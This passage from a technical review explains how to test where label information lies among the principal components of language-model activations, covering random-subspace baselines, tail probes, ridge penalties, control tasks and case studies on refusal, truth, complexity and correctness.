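Probing a random k-dimensional subspace gives a baseline for a probe on the top k components. In the earlier example of a 1,000-unit layer with class means 20 standard deviations apart, a random ten-dimensional subspace keeps on average one hundredth of the squared distance. The class means are then about 2 standard deviations apart, and a probe is right about 84% of the time. A probe on the top 10 components with 84% accuracy would therefore do no better than one on random directions. With 100 random dimensions, accuracy rises to about 99.9%.

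The tail probe usually has far more inputs than the top-k probe, which can give it an advantage. *Beyond Decodability* (2026) illustrates the effect with a probe that works in the opposite direction, predicting a speech model's activations from properties of the words. Reducing a 100-dimensional description of the words to 25 principal components left about 57% of its measured contribution, and reducing it to 10 left about 29%. The reduction also discards some information about the words, so it can't isolate the effect of dimensionality. A simple remedy is to also probe equal-sized blocks of principal components, such as 1–10, 11–20 and 21–30.

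### Why the tail needs its own probe

If a top-k probe matches the full probe, the first k components are enough to predict the label, but the other components may also carry the information. Suppose the components come from a large body of general text, and that in the labelled examples PC1 is +10 for one class and −10 for the other, while PC50 is +0.1 and −0.1. The top-1 probe and the full probe are both perfect. The tail probe, which uses every component except PC1, is also perfect, and only this result shows that the information is redundant.

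How much redundancy is possible depends on which data the components were fitted on. If they had been fitted on the labelled examples, PC1 and PC50 could not both follow the label exactly, because principal components are uncorrelated on the data used to fit them. Principal component analysis would merge the two coordinates into one component, leaving no second copy of the label in the tail. Partial redundancy would still be possible, particularly when the probe is scored by accuracy, because a probe can classify well without explaining most of the label's variance.

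A tail probe also has to be trained on the tail. Deleting the first k components and testing the old full probe doesn't show whether the label can still be decoded from the rest. In a control experiment, Punglia and colleagues removed ten principal components, fitted without language labels, from the activations of four models. The old probe's accuracy fell to between 19% and 36% in three models and stayed at 99% in the fourth (chance is about 9%). A probe retrained on what remained was 100% accurate in all four.

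The old probe had learned its weights on activations that included the deleted components. Removing them from the uncentred activations also removed part of the average activation, which can shift the probe's score for every language. The large drop therefore shows that the old probe depended on those ten directions, although a retrained linear probe could still identify the language without them.

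### A label curve to set beside the variance curve

For a score, one can calculate exactly how much each component contributes to an ordinary least-squares probe on the training data. Let zᵢ be the examples' coordinates along component i, and let y be the score, both with their means subtracted. Because the components are uncorrelated, the probe can fit each one separately, with weight

wᵢ = cov(zᵢ, y) / var(zᵢ).

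The prediction from component i has variance wᵢ² var(zᵢ), which is cov(zᵢ, y)² / var(zᵢ). The predictions from different components are uncorrelated, so their variances add up. Dividing by the variance of y gives the share of the score's variance that the first k components explain:

R²(k) = r₁² + r₂² + … + rₖ²,

where rᵢ is the correlation between component i and the score. Plotting this sum against k gives a cumulative label curve, which one can set beside the cumulative share of the activations' variance.

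The spectrum from the earlier comparison of formulas has one component with variance 100 and 99 components with variance 1. Suppose a score correlates at 0.3 with PC1, 0.6 with PC2 and 0.5 with PC40, and is uncorrelated with the others.

| First k components | Share of activation variance | Share of score variance, R² |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50.3% | 9% |
| 2 | 50.8% | 45% |
| 39 | 69.3% | 45% |
| 40 | 69.8% | 70% |
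| 100 | 100% | 70% |

PC2 adds half a percentage point to the variance curve and 36 points to the label curve. The two curves can differ this much because a component's correlation with the label doesn't depend on its variance.

A score's squared correlations with the components can't add up to more than 1, so only a few components can correlate strongly with it. For example, at most four can have a correlation of 0.5 or more. This limit and the formula above apply to the training examples. On new examples, the components are slightly correlated with each other, and R² has to be calculated from the prediction errors, so it can fall as k grows and even become negative.

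### How much R² noise produces

A score with no relation to the activations still has small correlations with the components in any finite sample. If one shuffles the scores of n examples, the expected value of each squared correlation is 1/(n − 1). Since the squared correlations add up, the expected in-sample R² is

k / (n − 1).

An ordinary regression on 4,096 components and 8,000 examples would appear to explain about half the variance of a score made of random numbers (4,096/7,999, or about 0.51). A regression on only the first ten components would appear to explain about 0.001 of it.

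Noise makes a label curve rise in a straight line, by the same amount for every component, so a real relationship in the first components can look as if it continues through the whole tail. Suppose the first 50 components truly explain 30% of a score and the rest explain nothing. With 8,000 examples, the in-sample curve would reach about 0.30 after 50 components and about 0.66 after all 4,096, and more than half of that final value would be noise.

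Testing on new examples removes this upward bias, but an unpenalised probe then pays for the noise it has learned. If the activations follow a Gaussian distribution and s² is the variance of the score that no linear probe could explain, the expected squared error is approximately

s² (1 − k/n) on the training examples and s² / (1 − k/n) on new ones.

In the example above, s² is 0.7 of the score's variance. A probe on the top 50 components would have a test R² of about 0.30, compared with about −0.43 for a probe on all 4,096. The k that gives the best test result therefore depends on the number of examples as well as the model.

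An experiment by Emneby, Yocum and Allen (2026), in *Pretty Linear Liars*, fits these formulas closely. They predicted people's year of birth, rescaled to have a variance of 1, from 4,096 coordinates in Llama-2-7B. An unpenalised probe trained on 6,400 of their 8,000 prompts had a squared error of 0.05 on those prompts and 0.38 on the rest. The ratio of these errors is 0.13, which matches the predicted ratio of (1 − 4,096/6,400)². Both errors imply that s² is about 0.14, so the best linear probe would explain about 86% of the variance. The training error alone would overestimate this at 95%, and the test error alone would underestimate it at 62%.

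### From class separation to accuracy

For a label with two classes, accuracy is a more familiar measure than R². Suppose the classes are equally common and a component follows a Gaussian distribution in each, with the same standard deviation. Let δ be the distance between the class means, measured in those standard deviations. The best threshold is halfway between the means, and its accuracy is Φ(δ/2), where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. Coding the classes as 0 and 1 gives a squared correlation of

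r² = δ² / (δ² + 4).

| Separation δ | Accuracy of the component alone | r² |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 59.9% | 0.06 |
| 1 | 69.1% | 0.20 |
| 2 | 84.1% | 0.50 |
| 4 | 97.7% | 0.80 |
| 6 | 99.9% | 0.90 |

Accuracy changes little once the classes are well separated, so the accuracy gained by adding the tail can understate how much label information the tail carries. For example, a top-k probe with an R² of 0.80 is right 97.7% of the time. If the tail has an R² of 0.15, the full probe is right almost every time, a gain of about two points, but a probe on the tail alone would be right 66% of the time.

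The values of δ² for separate components generally can't be added, because adding them assumes that the components are independent within each class. Principal components are uncorrelated over the pooled data, which generally makes them correlated within the classes. If the class means differ by dᵢ along component i and by dⱼ along component j, that difference contributes ¼ dᵢdⱼ to the pooled covariance. The pooled covariance is zero, so the average covariance within the classes must be −¼ dᵢdⱼ.

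When two components each have δ = 1, their within-class correlation is −0.25. Treating them as independent gives a predicted accuracy of 76.0% for the pair, but the actual accuracy is 79.3%. When each has δ = 2, the correlation is −1, and the pair separates the classes perfectly although each component alone is only 84% accurate. Adding the r² values and converting the total back to a separation gives the correct result.

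The classes can also differ only in the correlation between two components. If the correlation is +0.8 in one class and −0.8 in the other, with the same means and variances, the pooled correlation is zero. Every linear probe on the two components is then at chance, even though the product of their coordinates predicts the class well above chance. A flat label curve therefore rules out only a linear relationship between the components and the label.

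### How penalties and scaling decide which components count

Most probes include a ridge penalty, which adds γ times the sum of the squared weights to the squared error. Large weights become expensive, so the probe is less able to fit noise. For uncorrelated components, the problem again splits into one for each component. The weight w on a component with coordinate z minimises

Σ(wz − y)² + γw²,

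where the sum runs over the n examples. Setting the derivative to zero gives wΣz² + γw = Σzy, and dividing by n gives

w = cov(z, y) / (var(z) + γ/n).

Emneby and colleagues derive this formula to explain why unpenalised probes give so much weight to components with little variance. If a component is unrelated to a score with variance 1, its sample covariance with the score is typically about √(var(z)/n). Without a penalty, dividing by var(z) gives a weight of about 1/√(n var(z)), which grows without limit as the variance shrinks. With a penalty, the divisor can't fall below γ/n.

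The table uses n = 8,000 examples and a penalty of γ = 10,000, so γ/n is 1.25. Emneby and colleagues chose this penalty for year of birth by intervening on the model.

| Component's variance | Share of weight kept under the penalty | Typical noise weight, no penalty | Typical noise weight, with penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 98.8% | 0.0011 | 0.0011 |
| 1 | 44.4% | 0.0112 | 0.0050 |
| 0.01 | 0.8% | 0.1118 | 0.0009 |

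Without the penalty, the noise weight on the lowest-variance component is 100 times that on the highest-variance one. This doesn't show in the predictions, because weight times standard deviation is about 0.011 in every row. But the weights also determine the probe's direction in activation space, so the probe can point almost entirely along low-variance components that are related to the score only by chance.

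The same penalty can also hide real information. Suppose a score is exactly proportional to a component with a variance of 0.01. A tail probe with γ/n = 1.25 keeps only 0.8% of the correct weight, so its predictions are far too small and its R² is about 0.016. Rescaling every component to a variance of 1 first lets the probe keep 44% of the weight and raises R² to 0.69. With no penalty, R² is 1. The activations contain the same information in all three cases, and the correlation between prediction and score is 1 in each. Correlation is therefore worth reporting alongside R², although it won't solve the problem when higher-variance components add noise.

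Choosing the penalty separately for each probe, by cross-validation within the training set, makes the comparison fairer. The range of penalties has to include values of γ/n well below the variance of the tail components. Otherwise a tail probe may score at chance only because the penalty was too strong.

Penalties from different papers are hard to compare because some papers define the squared error as a sum and others as an average. *AdaptiveK* (Yao, Zhang and Du, 2025) tried seven penalties between 0.001 and 1,000 for a probe that predicts a text's complexity, and chose 100 by five-fold cross-validation. Its loss function uses an average, but its formula for the weights corresponds to a sum. With the 250,000 training texts used for the paper's smallest model, a penalty of 100 adds 50 to each component's variance under the loss function, but 0.0004 under the weight formula. Stating the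 amount added to the variance would remove the ambiguity.

Logistic regression, the usual probe for classes, has no such simple formula, but its penalty has a similar effect. In *A Systematic Comparison of Multilingual Interpretability Methods Reveals Anisotropy-Driven Failures*, Holmström, Bollmann and Kuhlmann (2026) compared probes on the first components with probes on the rest, without rescaling the components. The penalty therefore put the later components at a disadvantage, so it can't explain why probes on them identified languages better at some layers.

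As the penalty γ grows, a ridge probe's weights become proportional to the covariances, which for two classes are proportional to the differences between the class means. With a very strong penalty, the probe therefore has the same direction as a difference-of-means probe, which does not compensate for the small variance of quiet components. *Rhetorical Questions in LLM Representations* (2026) kept only the first 64 components after finding that a difference-of-means probe did about as well with them as with the full activations. Its later experiments applied other linear probes, including logistic ones, to those 64 components, on the grounds that the rest have negligible variance. The difference-of-means result is weak support for this, because a logistic probe can give a quiet component a large weight.

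### Control tasks

Even a linear probe can learn a lot by memorising. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, measured this with a control task. For a probe that predicts parts of speech, they assigned each word in the vocabulary a random part of speech and kept it the same wherever the word appeared. A probe can solve this task only by recognising each word and memorising its label. The probe's selectivity is its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task.

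They tested probes on the first layer of ELMo, an earlier recurrent language model:

| Probe | Real task | Control task | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| Linear, rank 10 | 97.0% | 64.0% | 33.0 |
| One hidden layer | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |

The probe with a hidden layer did barely better than the linear probe on the real task but was much better at memorising. Limiting the linear probe's weight matrix to rank 10 reduced memorising and barely hurt performance on the real task. A rank-10 probe differs from a top-10 probe in that it uses the labels to find its ten directions, while a top-10 probe uses the ten with the most variance.

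Control tasks detect whether a probe can score well by memorising each word's label, which ordinary shuffling misses. Shuffling labels row by row can give the same word different labels in training and test, so memorising words doesn't help and accuracy falls to chance. A control task instead gives each word one fixed random label, so a probe can score above chance by memorising words that appear in both training and test. If the split puts every occurrence of a word on one side, accuracy on the control task also falls to chance, and success on the real task can't come from memorising individual words.

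The same idea works for any feature that a probe might exploit. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) trains probes to predict whether patching a hidden state into the model will succeed. Earlier positions in the reasoning succeed more often, so a probe could do well by recognising the position alone. One control gives all states at a position the same random label, and another shuffles the real labels among the states at each position. The second control keeps each position's success rate, so a probe that does better on the real labels than on the shuffled ones must be using something other than position. All 50 probes at the layers of interest did better on the real labels.

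Several researchers have criticised control tasks. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) objects that fixing one label per word makes the control unlike language, where "love" can be a noun or a verb. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) questions the assumption that only the probe can learn a random task. Its method, which prompts the language model to do the task, reached 74% on the random labels. Judged by selectivity, it would have been the worst of the methods tested, although other tests suggested the opposite. *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (2020) proposes counting the bits needed to send the labels to someone who already has the activations. This measure penalises a probe that needs many examples or a complicated rule.

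Selectivity has a further limitation as a measure for comparing sets of components. A top-k probe may become more selective only because the first k components contain less information about which word is present, which lowers its accuracy on the control task. This can happen even if the components contain no more information about the label. It is therefore better to report both accuracies than only their difference.

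### Many components and the choice of k

Probing every component separately means running thousands of tests. At a 5% significance level, about 205 of 4,096 components unrelated to the label would pass by chance. Picking the best component also inflates the measured accuracy. With 1,000 test examples and two equally common classes, the best of 4,096 unrelated components would classify about 56% of the examples correctly.

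Emneby and colleagues used half of their prompts to find the components and the other half to measure each component's covariance with year of birth. Of the 4,096 covariances, 3,976 were within three standard errors of zero and 120 were outside. Noise alone would put about 11 outside, so roughly 110 components probably had a real relationship with year of birth, though the count doesn't show which ones. A Bonferroni correction that limits the chance of any false positive to 5% would require a covariance to be about 4.4 standard errors from zero.

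Shuffling the labels gives a threshold for the correlations without assuming a normal distribution. One shuffles the labels many times, records the largest correlation among all components each time, and sets the threshold at the value that only 5% of the shuffles exceed. If every row from a source has the same label, labels should be shuffled between whole sources, because shuffling individual rows would underestimate the noise.

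Trying 20 values of k and reporting the best test accuracy also gives a result that is too high, because the chosen value probably benefited from luck. Choosing the layer this way has the same effect. *Compression of Emotion in Language Model Representations* (2026) picked the layer where the activations clustered best by emotion, without keeping the probe's test data fully out of that choice. The paper therefore presents its probe results as evidence that the labels are linearly recoverable, not as an unbiased estimate of how well the best layer generalises.

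Repeating the probe with different numbers of components, k, shows how much accuracy depends on the choice of k. *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026) uses 16 components and reports that accuracy at the best layer stayed within a band of five percentage points for values of k from 4 to 64. This supports the choice of 16 within that range. The sweep can't show what the components after the 64th contain, because every probe in it started from PC1.

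Rules for choosing k from a curve can be fragile too. In *A Low-Rank Space Captures Linear Alignment Between LLM and Human Neural Activity*, Paris and Finn (2026) look for the smallest number of directions that reaches 99% of maximum performance. If a single curve peaks at an R² of 0.300, the threshold is 0.297. With 1,000 independent test examples, the standard error of such an R² is around 0.02, so on a flat curve noise could change k by hundreds of components. Paris and Finn reduce this risk by applying the rule to several percentiles of performance across many recording sites.

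A more stable choice is the smallest k whose cross-validated score on the training set is within one standard error of the best. One then refits the components and the probe on the whole training set and tests that k once. The tail probe should use the same k, because choosing a separate cutoff would make it easier to find one where the tail appears empty.

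## Where does label information lie among the components in practice?

Researchers have found label information in the first two components, spread over several hundred components, and in components with very little variance. Information about the same label can move from one component to another when the inputs change. Each study below ran only part of the procedure described above, so most show where a probe can read a label but not where else the information lies.

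### Rhetorical questions

*Rhetorical Questions in LLM Representations* tested whether linear probes can distinguish rhetorical questions, which make a point, from questions that ask for information. It probed layers throughout several models, chiefly Qwen3-32B and Llama-3.3-70B. The inputs were 4,997 questions from Twitter, each with the tweet before it, and 971 passages from Reddit. The probes used one activation per passage, taken from its last token.

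The paper evaluates probes by AUROC, the probability that a probe scores a randomly chosen rhetorical question above a randomly chosen informational one, so 0.5 is chance. A difference-of-means probe reached about 0.8 in the deeper layers. Restricting it to the first 64 components changed its AUROC by less than 0.01 across models and layers.

The paper's case for leaving the later components out of its other probes has two steps, and neither is safe.

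The 64th component holds well below 1% of the variance, but the later components together could still hold a large share, so the first step's conclusion that they hold only a minor share doesn't follow. For example, if the variances were proportional to 1, 1/2, 1/3 and so on over 3,199 components (the most that the 3,200 Twitter training examples allow), the 64th component would hold only 0.18% of the variance, but the components after it would together hold 45%.

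The second step infers that components with little variance hold little label information. A difference-of-means probe is weak evidence for this, as noted earlier, and an example shows how much it can miss. Suppose a loud component has class means 10 apart and a standard deviation of 10 within each class, while a quiet one has means 0.2 apart and a standard deviation of 0.1. If the two are uncorrelated over the pooled data, as principal components are, the AUROC values for Gaussian classes are:

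| Components available | Difference-of-means probe | Best linear probe |
|---|---|---|
| Loud only | 0.760 | 0.760 |
| Quiet only | 0.921 | 0.921 |
| Both | 0.760 | 0.985 |

The difference-of-means probe gives the high-variance component 50 times the weight of the low-variance one. Dropping the low-variance component has no visible effect on this probe, but it lowers the best linear probe's score from 0.985 to 0.760.

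The choice of weights mattered in the real data too. On the Twitter questions, logistic and support-vector probes reached 0.85–0.9 with the same 64 components, clearly better than the difference of means. On the Reddit passages, these probes were only slightly better than the difference of means, perhaps because they had just 384 training examples. A logistic probe on the components after the 64th would test the paper's inference directly.

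The result also depends on the inputs. Probe directions from the two datasets had a cosine similarity of only about 0.2–0.4, although each reached an AUROC of 0.7–0.8 on the other dataset. The 1% of Reddit passages that scored highest on the Reddit direction averaged 189 tokens, compared with 58.5 for the whole dataset. The leading components may therefore partly encode passage length, and a probe given only the length would show how much.

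### Refusals and wrong answers

When a language model doesn't know an answer, it can refuse or confidently give a wrong one. *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* probed for this difference just before the model produced its first word. On 784 factual questions, the main model, Qwen3-1.7B, gave 235 correct answers and 402 wrong ones, and refused 147 times. At each layer, the pipeline standardised the units, kept 16 principal components and trained a logistic probe on them.

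At the last layer, the sixteen-component probe separated refusals from wrong answers with 89.4% accuracy. Always guessing "wrong" would give 73.2%, and the best classifier that saw only features of the question reached 82.0%. At layer 18, a probe on just the first two components was 86.9% accurate. Information about refusal is therefore available from very few components, though the two-component and sixteen-component results come from different layers.

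This may be because the label almost coincides with a choice of opening word. Nearly all the refusals began with some version of "As of my knowledge cutoff", and the final activation is one linear step away from the scores for the next word, so that choice could easily make a large difference to the activation. The topic could also have helped the probe, since all the refusals concerned events after the model's training cutoff. But among questions about such events alone, the probe was 87.0% accurate, compared with 77.4% for the best question-only classifier.

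The paper also predicted whether the answer would be correct. The probe reached 82.4%, only 2.4 points above the best question-only classifier. Accuracy at the best layer stays within five points for 4 to 64 components, but this is less informative for correctness than for refusal because the five-point range is larger than the 2.4-point gain from using activations.

#### An apparent second copy

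One result looks like evidence that later components also carry the refusal label. A sparse autoencoder trained on the base version of the model learned a direction that promotes the word "as". This direction has a cosine of at most 0.37 with the span of the first 16 components, so about 86% of its squared length lies outside them. Yet an activation's coordinate along this direction separates refusals from wrong answers with an AUROC of 0.895, compared with 0.944 for the probe.

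The remaining 14% could explain this, because it lies in the first 16 components, which have the most variance. If those components had 100 times the variance of the others, they would account for about 94% of the variance along the direction. Removing that 14% from the direction and testing the rest would show whether the later components carry the label. The paper found that mixing the direction into the probe didn't improve it, which is consistent with the later components holding either a redundant copy of the label information or none.

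#### Correctness in two models

On PopQA, a separate set of factual questions, the correctness probe beat the question-only classifiers by 24.9 points for Llama 3.2 3B but only 4.4 points for Qwen3-1.7B. The Llama margin was still 20.8 points without refusals. So the first 16 components can hold a good deal of information about correctness.

The paper interprets the gap as a difference in how much linearly decodable information about correctness the two models contain. But the probes used only 16 components, so Qwen may hold the same information in lower-variance components. The sweep up to 64 components used the original 784 questions, so it doesn't rule this out for PopQA. Near-duplicate questions may also have inflated accuracy on the original set, because questions from the same template could appear in both the training and test folds during cross-validation.

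### Text complexity

Yao and colleagues trained a probe to predict a text's complexity rating from the activation of its last token. GPT-4.1-mini rated 250,000 training texts and 10,000 test texts from 0 to 10, based on aspects such as vocabulary, syntax and conceptual density. For Gemma-2-2B, they also trained probes on subsets ranging from the first 10 to the first 500 components.

| Components | Share of activation variance | Correlation with the rating | Squared correlation |
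|---|---|---|---|
| First 200 | 75.6% | 0.72 | 0.52 |
| First 400 | 88.4% | 0.76 | 0.58 |
| All | 100% | 0.79 | 0.62 |

The squared correlation is the share of the score's variance that the predictions explain after rescaling. The first 200 components explain about 83% as much of the score's variance as the full activation does, and they hold 76% of the activation variance. Label information therefore accumulates only a little faster than activation variance as components are added. Per percentage point of activation variance, the components after the 400th add roughly 60% as much label information as the first 200.

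We can also use the figures to estimate roughly how well a probe on only the tail components would do. In a least-squares probe, the components' contributions add up, so those after the 200th would explain about a tenth of the score's variance on their own, which corresponds to a correlation of about 0.3. A probe on those after the 400th would reach a correlation of about 0.2. Most of the information about complexity is therefore in the higher-variance components, but the later ones contain some too.

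The ridge penalty probably didn't hide much information in the tail. When Yao and colleagues varied it from 0.001 to 1,000, the typical prediction error for this model stayed between 1.1935 and 1.1937 points.

Yao and colleagues take the result as evidence that the model encodes complexity linearly, because a probe that memorised its training texts would need many more components. Accuracy on new texts is better evidence against memorisation. With 250,000 training texts and only about 2,300 weights, even the full probe could memorise little of its training data. Two hundred components are only about 9% of the total, but still far too many to call the label low-dimensional without further tests. Even so, a single direction could carry all of the complexity information and have small weights on hundreds of components.

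The size of a single component in this spectrum can be misleading, because the components after the first 200 together hold almost a quarter of the variance. Those after the first 64 must hold at least that much. The rhetorical-question study used other models and inputs, but we still can't assume that its first 64 components hold nearly all the variance.

### Truth in pairs of statements

A label's position among the components can change even when the model, layer and label stay the same. In *LLM Probing with Contrastive Eigenproblems*, Schouten and Bloem (2025) studied activations from layer 16 of Llama-2-7B on pairs of inputs that give opposite answers, such as the same question followed by "yes" or "no". They subtracted one activation from the other in each pair and found the principal components of the differences. They then used each of the first five components separately to classify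 which member of the pair was true.

They did this for nine datasets at two tokens, the answer and the full stop after it.

| Dataset | Best component at the answer | PC1 at the full stop | Best component at the full stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comparisons | PC1, 100% | 56% | PC4, 94% |
| Spanish–English translation | PC1, 98% | 99% | PC1, 99% |
| Cities | PC1, 99% | 51% | PC2, 97% |
| Amazon reviews | PC1, 94% | 53% | PC2, 92% |
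| IMDb reviews | PC1, 87% | 87% | PC1, 87% |
| EntailmentBank | PC1, 82% | 86% | PC1, 86% |
| SNLI | PC1 and PC3, 77% | 81% | PC1, 81% |
| COPA | PC2, 71% | 49% | PC5, 65% |
| RTE | PC2, 68% | 58% | PC2, 66% |

For the cities dataset at layer 16, a single component carries the truth label at both the answer and the full stop, but its rank changes. At the answer it is PC1, which separates true from false almost perfectly, and at the full stop it is PC2, which is 97% accurate. A researcher who looked only at PC1 would wrongly conclude that the layer does not represent truth at the full stop.

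Although contrast pairs tend to make the label PC1, a direction unrelated to truth can still have more variance. If a and b are the coordinates of the two members of a pair along some direction, then

Var(a − b) = Var(a) + Var(b) − 2Cov(a, b).

Along an ideal truth direction, b = −a, so if each coordinate has variance v, the difference a − b has variance 4v. Along an unrelated direction where a and b are independent and each has variance u, the difference has variance 2u. The unrelated direction therefore becomes PC1 if u is more than twice v. Extreme activation values at some full stops could produce a direction with such high variance, and repeating the analysis without the longest activation vectors would test whether they do.

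Schouten and Bloem avoid the problem by subtracting Var(a) and Var(b) from the variance of the difference. This leaves −2Cov(a, b), which is 2v for the truth direction and zero for the unrelated one, and they choose the direction that maximizes it. At the full stop, this raised accuracy from 56% to 93% for comparisons, from 51% to 99% for cities and from 53% to 93% for Amazon reviews. The method used no truth labels, so ranking directions by variance was the main obstacle in these three datasets.

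For COPA and RTE, none of the first five components predicts the labels well. The task in COPA is to choose which of two events is the more likely cause or effect of a third. Schouten and Bloem found that the leading direction from their own method tracked whether the event was pleasant or unpleasant, while the second predicted the correct choice with 70% accuracy. The pairs differed in pleasantness as well as correctness, and the leading direction captured the unintended difference.

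Layer 16 may still contain the RTE label despite the low accuracies. Schouten and Bloem compared their results only with other unsupervised methods, so the label could lie in later components, where a supervised probe would find it. Their components also describe differences within pairs, so their ranks may differ from those in an ordinary activation matrix, which also includes what the two members of a pair have in common.

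### Labels outside the leading components

Some labels can be decoded even though the highest-variance components don't show them. Miao, Cho and Ungar (2026), in *Correctness-Optimized Residual Activation Lens (CORAL)*, looked for information about correctness that three 7-billion-parameter language models fail to use when answering multiple-choice questions. In early layers, three components held over 90% of the variance but not the correctness signal.

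For each question, they ran the model once with each answer option and averaged the activations over that option's tokens. The probe predicted the difference between the ideal probability for option j and the model's probability pⱼ, which is 1 − pⱼ when the option is correct and −pⱼ when it is wrong. Most of the probes were small neural networks with four hidden layers rather than linear probes. They kept all options for a question together in either the training or the validation data.

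The choice of target partly explains why leading components would miss it. The probabilities for one question add up to 1, so the targets add up to

(1 − p of the correct option) − (sum of the other probabilities) = 0.

Any component with the same value for every option of a question has zero correlation with the target. All the options follow the same question, so the largest components probably reflect mainly what the question is about. These components can't help a linear probe here, however well the model can answer the question.

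The early layers are also a poor place to look for label information. Miao and colleagues used the probe's predictions to correct DeepSeek-7B-Chat's answer probabilities. Corrections based on layers 0–6 lowered accuracy, while those based on layers 17–21 raised it most. A probe on the leading components of those middle layers would be more informative than one on the early layers.

Miao and colleagues describe the correctness signal as distributed because removing individual features of a sparse autoencoder had negligible effects. A signal distributed over neurons and learned features isn't necessarily spread over many principal components, because a single direction can put a small weight on all 4,096 units. They also found that networks with one to three hidden layers did slightly worse than linear probes, which use only one direction.

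Training recency is a second example. Krasheninnikov, Turner and Krueger (2025), in *Fresh in memory*, fine-tuned Llama-3.2-1B on six similar datasets about different named entities, one after another. A linear probe could then distinguish entities in the early datasets from those in the late ones with about 90% accuracy, including entities that were not in the probe's training data. The leading principal components didn't show this information.

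A label can be easy to read and still lie far down the spectrum, because high accuracy requires little variance. By the earlier formulas for two Gaussian classes, a gap between the class means that gives 90% accuracy multiplies the variance along the probe's direction by only about 2.6. If the variances fall off as 1, 1/2, 1/3 and so on, this would lift a direction from 500th place to about 190th.

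### Do some kinds of label lie nearer the front?

The labels found in the leading components mostly concern what the model has just read or is about to write. Whether the model refuses almost determines its next word. Truth was usually PC1 at the answer token, where the two members of a pair differ. Rhetorical questions and complex texts differ from their alternatives in style, subject and perhaps length, and these differences can affect many components. Training recency is not obvious from the text. Miao and colleagues' target excludes everything that a question's options share.

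The inputs differ along with the labels, so these results don't yet show that labels visible in the text have high variance and hidden ones have low variance. The fine-tuning datasets were similar apart from their order, which left few large differences for the leading components to capture. A label's position among the components can also change, since truth in the cities dataset moved from PC1 to PC2 within one layer.

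Correctness seems to belong in both groups, but the studies define it differently. For Llama 3.2 3B on PopQA, the probe predicted whether the model would answer each of many different questions correctly. Components that reflect a question's subject or difficulty can help with this prediction. Miao and colleagues compared options for the same question, where such components have no linear relationship with the target. Both results could hold for one model at one layer.

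Four of the studies reported enough about their probes to compare the controls they used:

| Study | Probe on the full activation | Probe on later components only | Baseline without activations |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Rhetorical Questions in LLM Representations* | Difference of means only | None | None |
| *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* | None | None | Four question-only classifiers |
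| Yao and colleagues | Ridge probe | None | None |
| Schouten and Bloem | Unsupervised only | PC2 to PC5, one at a time | None |

None of the four compared the leading components with random subspaces of the same size. This matters most for text complexity, because 200 random directions might also predict the rating fairly well.

A fair comparison between kinds of label requires probing several labels on the same activations. Schouten and Bloem did nearly this by adding negated sentences to the cities dataset. The first direction they found separated true statements from false ones, the second separated statements by whether they would be true without any negation, and the third separated negated from unnegated sentences. But their method ranks directions by how strongly the inputs contrast along them, so it doesn't show which label's direction has the most variance. Projecting the original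 activations onto the three directions and comparing the variances would show this for that dataset.

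## If a few components carry all the label information, is the activation low-rank?

A few components can carry all the label information even when the activations have high rank, so this evidence alone doesn't show that they are low-rank. Suppose a probe on the first five components predicts a label as well as a probe on the full activation, and a probe on the remaining components is at chance. We then know where the linearly decodable information about that label lies, but not how much the activations vary in other directions. The converse does hold for exact rank. If the activations had an exact rank of 5, five components would carry everything that any probe could read.

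### One score needs one direction

A linear probe that predicts a single score computes w·x + b, where x is the activation, w is a list of weights and b is a constant. Moving x at right angles to w doesn't change w·x, so the prediction depends on only one direction, whatever the rank of the layer. Finding a direction that predicts the label is therefore not evidence of low rank.

A linear classifier for K classes computes K scores and picks the highest. Adding the same amount to every score doesn't change the choice, so only the differences between scores matter, and K − 1 of them determine the rest. A classifier with ten classes therefore uses at most nine directions in the activations, whether the layer has 100 units or 10,000.

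This limit applies to the linear information in the activations as well as to any one probe. *LEACE* (2023), which introduces a method for erasing a label from activations, proves that linear predictors can't beat a constant guess, under the usual convex loss functions, exactly when every class has the same mean activation. The linear information about a label therefore depends on the differences between class means. If class c makes up a share p_c of the examples and its mean is offset from the overall mean by m_c, then

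p₁m₁ + p₂m₂ + … + p_K m_K = 0,

so the K offsets span at most K − 1 dimensions. Erasing a two-class label from a layer of 4,096 units takes away one dimension and leaves 4,095, and the effective rank may hardly change.

Probing the components shows how the label's direction lies relative to the directions of greatest variance, which the one-direction argument can't establish. The label's direction could coincide with one of them or be at right angles to them all.

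### Two layers with 1,000 units

In layer A, PC1 has a variance of 5 and the other 999 components have a variance of 1 each. Two equally common classes have means of −2 and +2 on PC1 and a variance of 1 around each mean, which together give the variance of 5. The classes don't differ in any other direction. A probe on PC1 alone is right 97.7% of the time, and a probe on the other 999 components is at chance. Yet the participation ratio is

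(5 + 999)² / (25 + 999) ≈ 984,

and PC1 holds only 0.5% of the variance. One component carries all the label information in a layer whose effective rank is close to the maximum.

In layer B, PC1 has a variance of 10,000 and the others again have a variance of 1 each. The participation ratio is

(10,000 + 999)² / (10,000² + 999) ≈ 1.2.

This time the classes differ only along a direction perpendicular to PC1 that holds less than 0.01% of the total variance. Along that direction, the class means are −0.89 and +0.89, and the variance within each class is 0.2. A probe on the full activation is again right 97.7% of the time, but a probe on PC1 alone is at chance.

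The label's direction in layer B needn't match any single component. The other 999 variances are equal, so chance would determine which directions become PC2, PC3 and so on in a real sample. The label's direction would typically be a mixture of hundreds of these components, and a probe on the first 500 components would be right only about 79% of the time.

### The four combinations

Label information can be concentrated or dispersed whether the effective rank is high or low. In the table, "concentrated" means the label lies on PC1. "Dispersed" means the label's direction is an equal mixture of all the components, or of all except PC1 in the low-rank case. The full activation predicts the label equally well in every row.

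| Effective rank | Label information | Variances | Participation ratio | Accuracy, top 10 components | Accuracy, full activation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | Concentrated | 5, then 999 close to 1 | 984 | 97.7% | 97.7% |
| High | Dispersed | 1,000 close to 1 | about 1,000 | 54% | 97.7% |
| Low | Concentrated | 10,000, then 999 close to 1 | 1.2 | 97.7% | 97.7% |
| Low | Dispersed | 10,000, then 999 close to 1 | 1.2 | 53% | 97.7% |

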